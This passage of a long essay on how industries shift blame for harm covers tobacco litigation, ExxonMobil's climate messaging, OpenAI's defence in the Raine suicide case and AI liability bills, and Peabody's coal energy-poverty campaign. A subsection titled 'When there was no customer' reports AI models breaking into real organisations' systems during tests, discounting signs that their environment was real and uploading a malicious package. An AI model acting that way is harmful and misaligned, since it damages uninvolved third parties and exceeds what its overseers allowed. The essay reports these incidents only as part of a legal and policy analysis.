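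Whether a company could use the smoker's choice as a defence against a state depended on how the state framed its claim. If the state merely took over its patients' rights to sue, the company could raise every defence it could have raised against the patients. The states therefore claimed for their own losses, accusing the companies of deceiving the public or of profiting while others paid the costs. Florida also passed a law in 1994 that removed assumption of risk and comparative fault as defences in its Medicaid suit.

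The companies settled before any jury decided one of these cases, so it is unclear how well the theory would have held up. Some judges had dismissed parts of the states' claims because they considered a government's expenses too remote from the sale of a cigarette. The economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that smokers may cost a state nothing overall, since they pay cigarette taxes and often die before drawing many years of pensions or nursing care. His objection deserves an answer as accounting, but it was nearly unusable before a jury because a company would have had to argue that its customers' early deaths saved the state money.

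Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately in 1997 and 1998, for about $40 billion over 25 years. The Minnesota case also put millions of pages of industry documents into the public domain, as *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* notes, and later plaintiffs made heavy use of them. In November 1998 the other 46 states and the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Its main terms were:

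- The companies would pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue paying after that, with the amounts rising with inflation and falling if they sold fewer cigarettes.
- They would stop using cartoons, billboards, advertisements on public transport and clothing with brand names, and would not target young people.
- They would close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, the successor to the research committee they had founded in 1954, and pay for a new foundation to discourage youth smoking.
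- The states would give up their claims for past and future health costs. Individual smokers kept the right to sue.

The agreement did not require the states to spend the money on health. The companies raised their prices to cover the payments, so much of the money came from smokers. Because the payments depended on sales, the states gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

In *Smoking, Progressive Liberalism, and the Law*, a sympathetic response to Viscusi's work on the settlements, Kersch argues that opponents of tobacco made little progress against the defence that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke until they turned to scientific arguments that smokers were addicted and didn't understand the risks. This account fits the individual suits fairly well but explains the states' success less well, because the states' legal theory would have worked even if every smoker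 had been fully informed and free to quit.

### Florida's individual trials

The largest test of individual smokers' claims has been in Florida. In 1994 Howard Engle, a doctor, and other smokers sued on behalf of everyone in the state made ill by addiction to cigarettes, and in 2000 a jury awarded the group $145 billion in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court threw out the award in 2006 and broke up the group. It reasoned that questions such as how far each smoker was to blame had to be answered one person at a time. But it let individual smokers rely on several of the jury's findings, including that the companies had sold a dangerous, addictive product and hidden its dangers. Smokers still had to prove that they were addicted and that the addiction had caused their disease.

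The breakup into separate trials may have saved the companies more than any closing argument did. According to Risi and Proctor, about 250 of 800,000 potential claims had reached trial by 2019, and others had been settled out of court. The smoker's choice contributed to this result before any of the new juries heard about it, because individual blame was one of the reasons for holding separate trials.

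Smokers have done much better in these trials than they did before 1996. They won seven of the first nine, with awards from $600,000 to $30 million (Insurance Journal, 2009). By 2014 the verdicts were more mixed, and some awards reached tens of millions, according to CVN's *Ken Feinberg Details Fallout After $23.6B Verdict Against RJR*. That year a jury ordered R.J. Reynolds to pay a smoker's widow $23.6 billion in punitive damages, but the courts did not let the award stand. BloombergQuint's *Tobacco Liability Suits Are Still Smoldering in the Courts* puts typical awards in the millions and cites an estimate that the trials could continue until 2075. Juries were still deciding cases in early 2026, when Crisco, in *Engle Progeny*, reported a $675,000 verdict for a smoker who had needed a lung transplant.

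### Blaming the smoker without saying so

Risi and Proctor studied the closing arguments from both sides in 159 of these trials between 2008 and 2016. The 318 arguments contain more than ten million words from the smokers' lawyers and about as many from the companies' lawyers. Risi and Proctor gave each word or phrase two scores. The first is the share of its uses that came from the smokers' lawyers, adjusted for the slightly different lengths of the two collections. A score of 0.8 means that the smokers' lawyers used the word or phrase four times as often as the companies' lawyers did.

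A single lawyer's verbal habit can distort that score, so the second score measures consistency. It is the probability that a randomly chosen closing argument for a smoker uses the word more often than a randomly chosen one for a company. The probability was 96 percent for "they", which usually referred to the companies. Company lawyers more often said "he" and "she", meaning the smoker.

Some of the counts that Risi and Proctor report are very lopsided:

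| Word or phrase | Uses by company lawyers | Uses by smokers' lawyers |
|---|---:|---:|
| "decision" or "decisions" | 2,857 | 761 |
| "enjoyed smoking" | 307 | 50 |
| "had the ability to quit" | 241 | 2 |
| "chose to continue" | 103 | 1 |
| "free choice" | 32 | 450 |
| "profits" | 1 | 204 |
| "their customers" | 3 | 199 |
| "replacement smokers" | 0 | 173 |

Although "free choice" was the tobacco industry's own slogan, its lawyers hardly used the phrase in court. Smokers' lawyers used it instead, often by quoting a 1980 industry document: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'"

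Company lawyers presented a smoker's life as a series of decisions. They described what the smoker knew and enjoyed and when he or she could have stopped, and left the jury to conclude that the smoker was responsible. In one closing argument, a lawyer said of the smoker, "Nobody made Mr. Barbose's decisions for him." Lawyers seldom used the phrase "common knowledge". Instead, they brought out testimony from husbands, daughters and friends who had begged the smoker to quit, and used it as evidence against the smoker. They had learned to do this from mock trials in the 1980s.

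In court, tobacco companies conceded that cigarettes are addictive but denied that the particular smoker in the case was addicted. They argued that a smoker who had quit had been free to do so all along and that one who had not quit lacked motivation, which meant almost nobody could count as addicted.

The law partly explains the pattern. Each smoker had to prove addiction, and the earlier jury had made findings about the companies' conduct, so much of what remained to argue about was the smoker's life. Any competent defence lawyer would have talked about it. But the mock-trial papers show that the industry preferred this approach decades before the Florida rules existed. Risi and Proctor did not compare the lawyers' words with the verdicts, so they can't say whether avoiding "free choice" won any cases. Proctor has testified for smokers in such trials, although others can easily check the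 word counts.

### How blame changes the award

Suppose a jury decides that a smoker's illness caused $1 million in losses and that the smoker was 40 percent to blame. Comparative fault cuts the award by 40 percent, so the company pays $600,000. If the jury puts 80 percent of the blame on the smoker, the company still pays $200,000 in states with "pure" comparative fault, but nothing in states with the "modified" kind, such as New Jersey, whose rule applied in Rose Cipollone's case.

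Florida had a pure comparative negligence rule when the Engle smokers sued. The state moved to a modified rule for most negligence cases in 2023, but the old rule still applies to the earlier suits. *$350K Verdict in Tobacco Trial Against RJR Likely to Be Slashed* (Crisco, 2026) describes a recent case. Ralph Palmieri smoked for about 50 years, quit after a heart attack in 1992 and died in 2002. His family's lawyer suggested that he might bear up to 10 percent of the blame, while R.J. Reynolds's lawyer told jurors there was no evidence that he had wanted to quit earlier. In March 2026 the jury set the damages at $350,000 and put 80 percent of the blame on Palmieri, which would leave his children $70,000. The Cipollone jury had divided the blame the same way 38 years earlier, when there was less evidence against the industry.

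Other juries have been far less receptive to this defence. In the 2019 trial of *Caprio v. Philip Morris* (LexisNexis), the jury put 2 percent of the blame on the smoker and 49 percent on each of two companies. It set damages at $9.2 million, then added about $74.1 million against each company in a second phase. In *Irimi v. R.J. Reynolds* (LexisNexis), a 2024 jury put 10 percent of the blame on the smoker.

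A finding of intentional wrongdoing can prevent a court from reducing a smoker's damages for the smoker's share of the blame. Florida's comparative fault law, which provides for this reduction, excludes actions based on an intentional tort, a deliberate legal wrong such as fraud. Tobacco companies argued that the smokers' suits were basically about a defective product, so the reduction should apply even when a jury also found that the companies had deliberately hidden the dangers. The Florida Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds* in 2017. The jury had awarded $10.5 million in compensation and put 25 percent of the blame on the smoker, and the trial judge had cut the award to $7.875 million. The Supreme Court restored the full amount because the jury had also found intentional wrongdoing.

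Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and finds the smoker 40 percent to blame. If it finds only negligence or a defective product, the smoker receives $600,000, but if it also finds fraud, the smoker can receive the full $1 million. A lawyer who claims fraud can therefore admit that the client made bad decisions and still seek the full award, provided that the lawyer has not given up the right to it by promising the jury that its division of blame will reduce the award.

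## Shifting responsibility to users: ExxonMobil's motorists and OpenAI's customers

When a cigarette company blames smokers for their illness, it can argue that they accepted the risk. An oil company cannot make that argument about climate change, because most of the damage from a driver's petrol falls on other people, many of whom have never owned a car. The oil industry instead argues that its customers caused the harm.

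### "Risk" and "demand" at ExxonMobil

The most detailed evidence comes from *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), in which Supran and Oreskes, both then at Harvard, compared 180 documents from ExxonMobil and the companies that merged to form it. The documents were internal papers, peer-reviewed articles and advertorials (paid columns laid out like opinion pieces) from *The New York Times*.

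The researchers first used software to find words and phrases that were much more common in one group of documents than in another. They then ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds themes by detecting which words tend to occur together, so they did not have to choose the themes beforehand. Finally, they read the advertorials and worked out how each one framed the problem and who or what it blamed.

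ExxonMobil's public texts relied heavily on the words "risk" and "demand". According to DeSmog's *New Study Decodes ExxonMobil’s ‘Modern’ Climate Misinformation* (2021), the company's main environmental reports tied "risk" more closely to climate change than any other word. "Risk" is a reasonable word for future damage, but it implies that the damage may never happen, and the planet was already warming. The word allowed the company to stop disputing the science without quite conceding it. Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity* dates this move away from open obfuscation to the early 2000s.

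The word "demand" made emissions look like the result of what people want, and ExxonMobil look like a mere supplier. The company's advertisements offered tips such as "Improve your gas mileage", and one from 2008 recommended more efficient vehicles to cut greenhouse gases. Supran and Oreskes call the combined message the "Fossil Fuel Savior" frame. They think it copied the tobacco industry's method of shifting responsibility from the seller to the buyer, and they expected oil companies to use it against lawsuits and regulation.

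Counting words shows what a company emphasised, but not why, or whether readers believed it. Advertisements address consumers, so they naturally mention them more than scientific papers do. Mobil bought most of the advertorials published before the 1999 merger, while most of the internal papers came from Exxon, so part of the contrast is between two companies. ExxonMobil raised this objection to an earlier study by the same two researchers, but it does not explain the later advertisements, which the merged company published. ExxonMobil's spokesman dismissed the 2021 study as part of a litigation strategy against energy companies, which does not answer its findings about "risk" and "demand".

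Ecologists developed the idea of an "ecological footprint" in the 1990s, and BP popularised the personal carbon footprint between 2004 and 2006. Supran and Oreskes note that this was part of its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, which cost more than $100 million a year. BP's footprint calculator was arithmetically sound, and some people surely used less energy because of it. But its calculation started from a household, so it led to decisions that a household can make, such as buying a smaller car, and not to decisions that only BP could make, such as how much to spend on new oil fields.

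### How much of the blame belongs to demand

Demand does drive emissions. Customers release most of the greenhouse gas from a barrel of oil, usually estimated at 80 percent or more, when they burn the fuel. If ExxonMobil stopped pumping, other producers would replace much of its oil, though probably at a higher price. Many people who blame oil companies also vote against petrol taxes.

But the companies helped to shape that demand. A motorist can choose a car, but has little say over whether the town has a bus service or whether Congress puts a price on carbon. Oil companies spent heavily to influence these public decisions, and for years they disputed the science that might have changed voters' minds. Drivers deserve some of the blame, but that does not reduce the blame a supplier deserves for misleading them.

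The argument has impressed at least one judge. Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies, including ExxonMobil and BP, over the cost of protecting the cities from rising seas. All the parties accepted that fossil fuels were warming the planet. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in June 2018, asking whether it was fair to blame those who "supplied what we demanded". The "we" included the cities, which had relied on oil for a century. But he dismissed the case mainly because he considered global warming a matter for Congress and the president. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2020 over whether the case belonged in federal court, without deciding whether Alsup was right about fairness.

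### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Some of AI developers' customers come to harm, and others harm someone else. *Raine v. OpenAI* is about the first kind. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him.

OpenAI filed its answer in the California Superior Court in San Francisco (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*) in November 2025. Like the tobacco companies, it argued in the alternative. It denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, but added that if anything could be called a cause, the harm came "in whole or in part" from his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Futurism). Under this argument, the family gets nothing if the misuse was the whole cause,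 and comparative fault may reduce what they get if it was part of the cause.

OpenAI based the misuse claim on its contract with users. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. TechSpot adds that OpenAI cited a clause against relying on what the chatbot writes. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

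The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. The family alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market and loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm. If a jury accepts that, it would mean the design invited the behaviour OpenAI calls misuse.

OpenAI's rule against using its product for self-harm also weakens its contract argument, because it evidently foresaw that someone might do so. A manufacturer in California generally has to allow for misuse that it could have foreseen, so "unforeseeable" is the most important word in OpenAI's list. The appeal to choice is weaker than it was for cigarettes, because Raine was a minor in distress, whereas tobacco companies could say that the plaintiffs had gone on smoking as adults. OpenAI has a better argument about causation,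 since suicide usually has several causes and a jury would have to decide whether Raine would have lived if the chatbot had responded differently.

The filing settled nothing, because a defendant's answer lists the defences it wants to keep available. Many more plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026 and five private complaints from about the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in San Francisco that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. When a state sues over a company's general practices, the conduct of any one user matters less, as the tobacco companies found in the 1990s.

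In some places, companies can also no longer escape liability by blaming the AI itself. Air Canada once refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a grieving passenger, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, and MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes the case as a reference point for lawmakers. A California law, AB 316, now stops companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They may still dispute causation, say that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that the plaintiff shares the fault, so OpenAI can still try to blame a user.

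### When a customer harms somebody else

In March 2025, in comments on the White House's planned AI strategy, Google asked for a rule that would not hold developers responsible for misuse by the people and businesses who use their models. It argued that whoever controls a step in the process should answer for that step, and that developers often cannot see what their customers do.

This is sensible in many cases. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to reject loan applicants after the developer has warned against doing so, the bank made the decision and knows its applicants. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the criminal is mainly to blame. But blaming the criminal does not help a hospital whose records the software has locked, since the criminal may be untraceable or have no money, and the hospital never agreed to any terms of use. Courts can hold more than one party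 responsible for the same injury. Google's principle supports holding the developer responsible too, because only the developer controls how to train the model, which requests it refuses and how widely to release it.

The principle matters most when the harm is very large. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The bill would protect developers from liability when a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, causes death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This would include cases in which the model helps someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would lose the protection if they caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly". They would also have to publish a safety plan, though the bill had no means of enforcing this.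 Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February, and it went to the Illinois Senate's committee on AI and social media (PPC Land, 2026).

Under such a law, a victim would have to prove in court that the developer was reckless, not merely careless, to receive anything. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that for highly dangerous activities a company's state of mind typically does not matter. Under this rule, called strict liability, a firm that demolishes buildings with explosives pays for a neighbour's cracked walls however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on stricter bills, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI answered that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

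Limiting liability has a respectable precedent. In 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full risk of a nuclear accident, Congress capped what plant operators could owe. But it also made the operators carry insurance, and later contribute to a shared fund, so there would be money for the victims. The Illinois bill instead asked for a published plan. If an engineered virus started a pandemic, nearly all the victims would be people who had never used the developer's product, and the bill could leave them with no one to sue but whoever released the virus.

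### When there was no customer

In the summer of 2026, AI models did damage that no customer had asked for. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

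The user-responsibility argument does not apply in these cases, because the companies whose systems the models entered had not bought anything, accepted any terms or typed any instruction. Google's rule that responsibility follows control would make the developer answerable for a test it set up. Responsibility is less clear in a separate July incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running that test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and its choices contributed to the incident. Even so, the maintainer of the software project that Anthropic's model targeted had no part in it.

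A developer can still call such an event an accident, and under ordinary negligence law that may be enough to avoid liability. The injured company would have to prove that the developer had been careless, but the developer would hold most of the evidence. The injured company might not know whom to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups complained to Senate leaders in September that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

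Members of Congress have proposed to change this. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would class AI systems as products, and *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares them to a defective toy car that injures a child. That bill was mainly about consumers and their children. By October 2026 attention had turned to third parties, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for them to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents.

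The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, would go further. Among other things, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer could therefore not escape liability by showing that nobody had meant the model to attack anyone. When presenting the outline, Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, linked it to the summer's events, saying that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

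Europe has the same gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the incidents have intensified debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, before a model goes on sale.

### The case against making developers pay

Developers and their allies also argue that liability would slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can fully predict what a general-purpose model will do, so a developer liable for every unintended action would sometimes pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Insurers may be unable to price the risk, and the largest companies could bear that more easily than smaller competitors.

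Supporters of liability answer that unpredictability is a reason to make the developer pay, since the developer decides when a model is predictable enough to release. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before release. The objection about lost benefits is weakest for tests, because making a developer pay for a break-in during a test would not deprive customers of a useful product. The developer can also greatly reduce the risk by checking that the test machines are offline.

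Liability is less useful against the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, the threat of having to pay even more has little further effect. This is a good reason to require insurance, or to set safety rules that apply before a model is built or released, but it doesn't excuse the developer from paying what it can.

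## Peabody Energy and the claim that coal ends energy poverty

A company that cannot blame its customers for the harm can still argue that people need its product. The coal industry's best-known version of this argument came from Peabody Energy of St Louis, then the world's largest private-sector coal company. Most of the people Peabody invoked were villagers in Africa and Asia who had never bought its coal and who had no electricity or cooked over open fires.

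On 26 February 2014, Peabody launched "Advanced Energy for Life", a campaign about energy poverty, which means lacking electricity or clean cooking, or being unable to afford enough energy. In Peabody Energy's *Advanced Energy for Life Campaign Launched to Build Awareness and Support* (2014), the chief executive, Gregory Boyce, said that 3.5 billion people lacked adequate energy and that this caused more than 4 million deaths a year. He called this the real crisis, as opposed to "an environmental crisis predicted by computer models".

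But Peabody mainly asked for policies in countries where nearly everybody already had electricity. In the United States, it wanted the government to protect existing coal plants from "regulatory overreach". In Australia, it wanted support for the new government's plans to end the carbon tax and scale back renewable energy targets. The Huffington Post reported that the campaign used its website to urge the US Environmental Protection Agency to stop setting pollution limits for coal plants. It also found sponsored articles about coal on TMZ, a celebrity gossip site. Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm that had helped build the National Smokers Alliance, confirmed that it was working on the campaign.

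Peabody's most ambitious target was the G20, the group of large economies whose leaders met in Brisbane that November. In August Charles Meintjes, president of the company's Australian business, presented slides to a G20 workshop on energy access. In *Coal*, Meintjes (2014) called coal "the only affordable fuel, at scale" for meeting rising energy needs. The slides also covered industrial electricity prices in Europe and unemployment in Spain, which have little to do with energy poverty. The last slide stated the aim of "Systemically Changing the Way People Think About Coal". Matthew Dornan, an economist at the Australian National University who attended, told Graham Readfearn of *The Guardian* that Peabody had conflated energy poverty with promoting coal. New Matilda's *Climate Change Warriors Plea For Leaders To Resist Coal Lobby* relays the exchange.

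Glenn Kellow, Peabody's president, spoke at a side event just before the summit. His proposals included putting energy poverty on the G20's 2015 agenda and increasing development-bank funding for electricity (Peabody Energy, *Peabody President & COO Glenn Kellow Outlines Plan To Reduce Energy Inequality*, 2014). The G20 adopted a plan on energy access in 2015, but it had taken up the subject before Kellow spoke, as the August workshop shows. In their Brisbane statement, the leaders endorsed strong action on climate change, although the Australian hosts had tried to keep the meeting focused on economics.

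### Likes, a banned advertisement and a candlelit childhood

Kellow announced in Brisbane that about half a million citizens of 48 nations had urged the G20 to do more about energy poverty. The campaign's *Lights On Project* (2014) page set a goal of 150,000 supporters and asked visitors to "like" it. A Peabody spokesperson confirmed to DeSmog that the supporters were people who had liked the campaign on social media (*Coal Giant Peabody Energy Denies Social Media Poverty Campaign Is Bogus*, 2014). Climate campaigners noticed sudden jumps in its following and accused Peabody of buying likes. Peabody denied it, and the jumps do not prove it. But even half a million genuine likes would be very weak evidence of what people without electricity wanted, since few of them were on Facebook.

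The conservation charity WWF complained to Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, about a newspaper advertisement from the campaign. The ASA ruled on three points in August 2014. It rejected WWF's objection to calling energy poverty the world's number one crisis, because readers would recognise this as Peabody's opinion. It also rejected the complaint that the advertisement misleadingly presented Peabody as working to solve energy poverty while omitting the damage coal does. The ASA reasoned that the advertisement had not presented coal as the only solution, and that some people did believe cheap fossil energy should come first and cleaner energy later.

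The ASA upheld the complaint about "clean coal". Peabody argued that the industry used the term for equipment that cuts pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, and that it had promised only to "improve" emissions in the advertisement. The ASA thought ordinary readers would take "clean" to mean that the process produced no carbon dioxide or other emissions. It banned the advertisement in that form.

Peabody nevertheless welcomed the decision. Its statement *UK Advertising Standards Authority Decision Supports Open Discussion Of Coal's Vital Role* (2014) described the ruling on "clean coal" as a call for "greater clarification" and did not mention the ban. Darby observed in *'Clean coal' advert banned by UK watchdog* that both sides could claim victory. The ASA had considered only whether readers would be misled, not whether coal helps the poor. It allowed the appeal to a greater good because it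 was an opinion, but ruled against "clean coal" because the phrase had a meaning that could be checked. In its defence to the ASA, Peabody also used an older argument, citing a report suggesting that extra carbon dioxide could be good for the environment because it had increased crop production.

Press coverage damaged the campaign more than the regulator did. In May 2015 Suzanne Goldenberg reported in *The Guardian* that Boyce had claimed in a slide that more energy would have sped up the distribution of a hypothetical Ebola vaccine. Public health experts called the claim "ludicrous, insulting and opportunistic", according to DeSmog's *Peabody Energy's Insincere 'Energy Poverty' Campaign Takes Major Hit* (2015). Goldenberg also looked into a campaign video, "From Candles to Computers", about Linda Jing, who had done her schoolwork by candlelight in rural China until coal power arrived. She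 found that Jing, by then a Monsanto executive, had grown up in relative prosperity as the daughter of a senior figure in the local coal industry.

### What Peabody spent on the poor

*All talk, no action* (Campbell, Amos and Scarlett, 2014), published by the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the industry, used coal companies' own reports to examine their work on energy poverty. Peabody gave nearly $5 million to charity in 2013, or 0.07 percent of its revenue, including $670,000 for "mining and coal education" but nothing for energy access. Several of its competitors did bring power to villages, but without using coal. Adani put up solar street lights in India, BHP Billiton supported a solar project in Pakistan, and the Thai company Banpu built a diesel-powered grid for 85 houses near one of its Indonesian mines.

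These findings are good evidence that Peabody treated energy access as a publicity theme and not as a programme, but weaker evidence about whether coal can end energy poverty. A power station would be far too large for 85 houses, so a company doing charity near its mines would naturally choose something smaller. A poor country that wants steel mills and cold stores needs much more power, and Peabody's choice of gifts does not settle how to supply it.

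### Does limiting coal harm the poor?

Peabody argued that energy lifts people out of poverty, that coal is the cheapest source of energy, and that limits on coal therefore harm the poor.

The claim about energy is largely true. Electric light gives people more hours to work and study, and refrigerators preserve food and vaccines. Campbell and colleagues agree that quality of life improves as electricity use rises from very low levels, but they say the relationship fades once people have basic access. They point out that Mexico used less electricity per person than Brazil or China but scored highest of the three on the UN's Human Development Index. Three middle-income countries are too few to establish that the relationship fades, and no country has become rich on very little electricity.

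But Peabody kept replacing "energy" with "coal". It claimed in its slides a "near-perfect correlation" between coal use and world economic output. Both had risen since 1970, but so had many other things, and Campbell and colleagues found that coal use was flat from 1988 to 2002 while the world economy grew strongly. The figure of 4 million deaths is a more serious problem for Peabody's argument, because it is an estimate of deaths from household smoke, which comes mostly from cooking with wood, dung, charcoal and, in some places, coal. Better stoves and bottled gas do more to prevent these deaths than a new power station, which may prevent few of them because families who get electricity often use it for lighting and go on cooking with wood.

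Whether coal was the cheapest source depended on where people lived. Campbell and colleagues used 2012 International Energy Agency (IEA) cost figures for sub-Saharan Africa, which spread the cost of building and running a system over all the power it produces. Within about a kilometre of an existing grid, connecting to it was cheapest. More than three kilometres away, grid power cost almost $500 per megawatt-hour, substantially more than local solar, wind or small hydroelectric systems. Most people without electricity lived in the countryside, so for many of them the cost of extending the grid outweighed the savings from coal's cheaper fuel.

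Even people who live near a coal plant may lack electricity. Grist reported that some 15,000 homes in the Navajo Nation, in the American Southwest, had no electricity, although Peabody mined coal there and a nearby plant burned it to supply growing cities elsewhere.

India offers the best evidence both for and against Peabody's claim. Its coal-fired capacity more than doubled between 2002 and 2013, from 72 to 153 gigawatts, while the number of rural households with electricity rose by only 6.4 percent, according to an Indian study that Campbell and colleagues quote. India's censuses recorded faster progress, from 44 percent of rural homes in 2001 to 55 percent in 2011, but hundreds of millions of people still had no electricity at home. Coal did supply most of the power for nearly all the remaining households, as Peabody said it would, but only after the government paid for the poles and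 wires to connect them in the late 2010s.

Kellow also cited an unnamed study that credited coal with bringing energy to 830 million people since 1990, 13 times as many as wind and solar. This may well be roughly true, but solar panels were too expensive to compete for most of those years, so the comparison is better evidence about the past than about what a country should have built after 2014. Campbell and colleagues reported forecasts that large solar and wind plants would undercut coal in India and China between 2020 and 2025, and the forecasts were about right. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 percent of the renewable projects completed worldwide in 2024 produced power more cheaply than any new fossil alternative. Such comparisons leave out much of the cost of supplying power after dark. They also understate the cost of solar in Africa, where interest rates are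 high, because almost the whole cost of a solar plant is paid upfront.

Peabody's conclusion would not follow even if coal were still the cheapest fuel. A pollution limit on a power station in Ohio does not take electricity from anyone in Rajasthan. If anything, it lowers American demand for coal, which makes coal slightly cheaper for Indian buyers. Only limits on what poor countries may build, or on the loans they need to build it, could have the effect Peabody described.

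Its argument also left out the damage that burning coal does to poor people, counting only what coal power adds to their incomes. *Shock Waves*, a 2015 World Bank report, estimated that climate change could push more than 100 million additional people into poverty by 2030, through failed harvests, disease and disasters. The report partly supports Peabody. It found that rapid growth shared with the poor would prevent most of that increase, since people with savings, solid houses and clinics cope better with floods. But growth offers less protection as warming continues, and coal emits more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than any other major fuel.

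### The African case for gas

Several African leaders and development economists make an argument similar to Peabody's, but about gas rather than coal. At the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, more than thirty countries and institutions promised to stop using public money for most fossil fuel projects abroad. That year Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice-president, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that such policies would stifle Africa's development while rich countries kept burning gas at home. Vijaya Ramachandran, a development economist, called them "colonialism in green".

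Emissions estimates support the case for gas in Africa. Todd Moss, who runs a research group on energy in poor countries, calculated that global emissions would rise by less than 1 percent if sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, tripled its electricity consumption using only gas. The IEA estimated in 2022 that burning all the gas discovered in Africa but not yet approved for development would bring the continent's share of historical global emissions to 3.5 percent. Gas plants can run at night and back up solar farms. Gas is also a raw material for fertiliser, and bottled gas replaces the wood and charcoal whose smoke kills people.

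The financing rules may also restrict the wrong projects. Private investors will usually finance a terminal that ships African gas to Europe, because European buyers can pay in hard currency. They are much less willing to finance a power station that sells to a struggling national utility, which is where a development bank's loan matters most. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments sought African gas for their own use, which made it even harder for them to explain why Africans should not burn it.

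There are good objections to expanding gas power in Africa. Nigeria has the continent's largest gas reserves, yet it has more people without electricity than any other country because its grid is decrepit and its power companies cannot collect enough money to pay for fuel. More gas would not fix either problem. A government that borrows for a gas plant may still be repaying the loan after solar power and batteries have become cheaper. African environmentalists such as Mohamed Adow of Power Shift Africa oppose new gas for such reasons, and leaders of gas-producing states have an interest in selling it. Africans are also buying solar panels without waiting for policy. The energy think tank Ember found that Africa's solar panel imports from China rose 60 percent in the year to June 2025.

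The African case for gas is therefore stronger as a claim about fairness than as a prediction that gas will connect the poor to electricity. The fairness claim is hard to rebut because countries that did little to cause global warming are asking for room to use gas, which emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned for power, though methane leaks reduce this advantage. The African case does not support cancelling pollution limits in the United States or Australia, where Peabody concentrated its demands.

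There is also some evidence that African officials did not regard Peabody as speaking for them. In early 2015 the Energy and Policy Institute, which campaigns against fossil fuel lobbying, interviewed energy and finance ministers and investors at the Powering Africa Summit in Washington. Many had never heard of Peabody's campaign, and all but one saw no role for the company's coal in Africa, according to the institute's account, *Peabody's Energy Poverty Campaign Versus Reality at Powering Africa Summit*. The institute did not say how many people it interviewed, and the interviewees knew or could easily have guessed what the interviewers thought of coal.

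### Bankruptcy and the banks

When Kellow asked in Brisbane for development-bank funding, the banks had already begun to withdraw from coal. In July 2013 the World Bank decided to finance coal plants only in rare circumstances, and the main European development banks also adopted limits that year. Meintjes's slides quoted the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, as saying that where coal was the only option, "we have to look at that." Four years later, Kim withdrew the bank's support for a proposed coal plant in Kosovo. He said that the bank's rules required it to choose the cheapest option and that renewables had become cheaper than coal. The bank also stopped financing oil and gas exploration and extraction after 2019, with exceptions for gas in the poorest countries.

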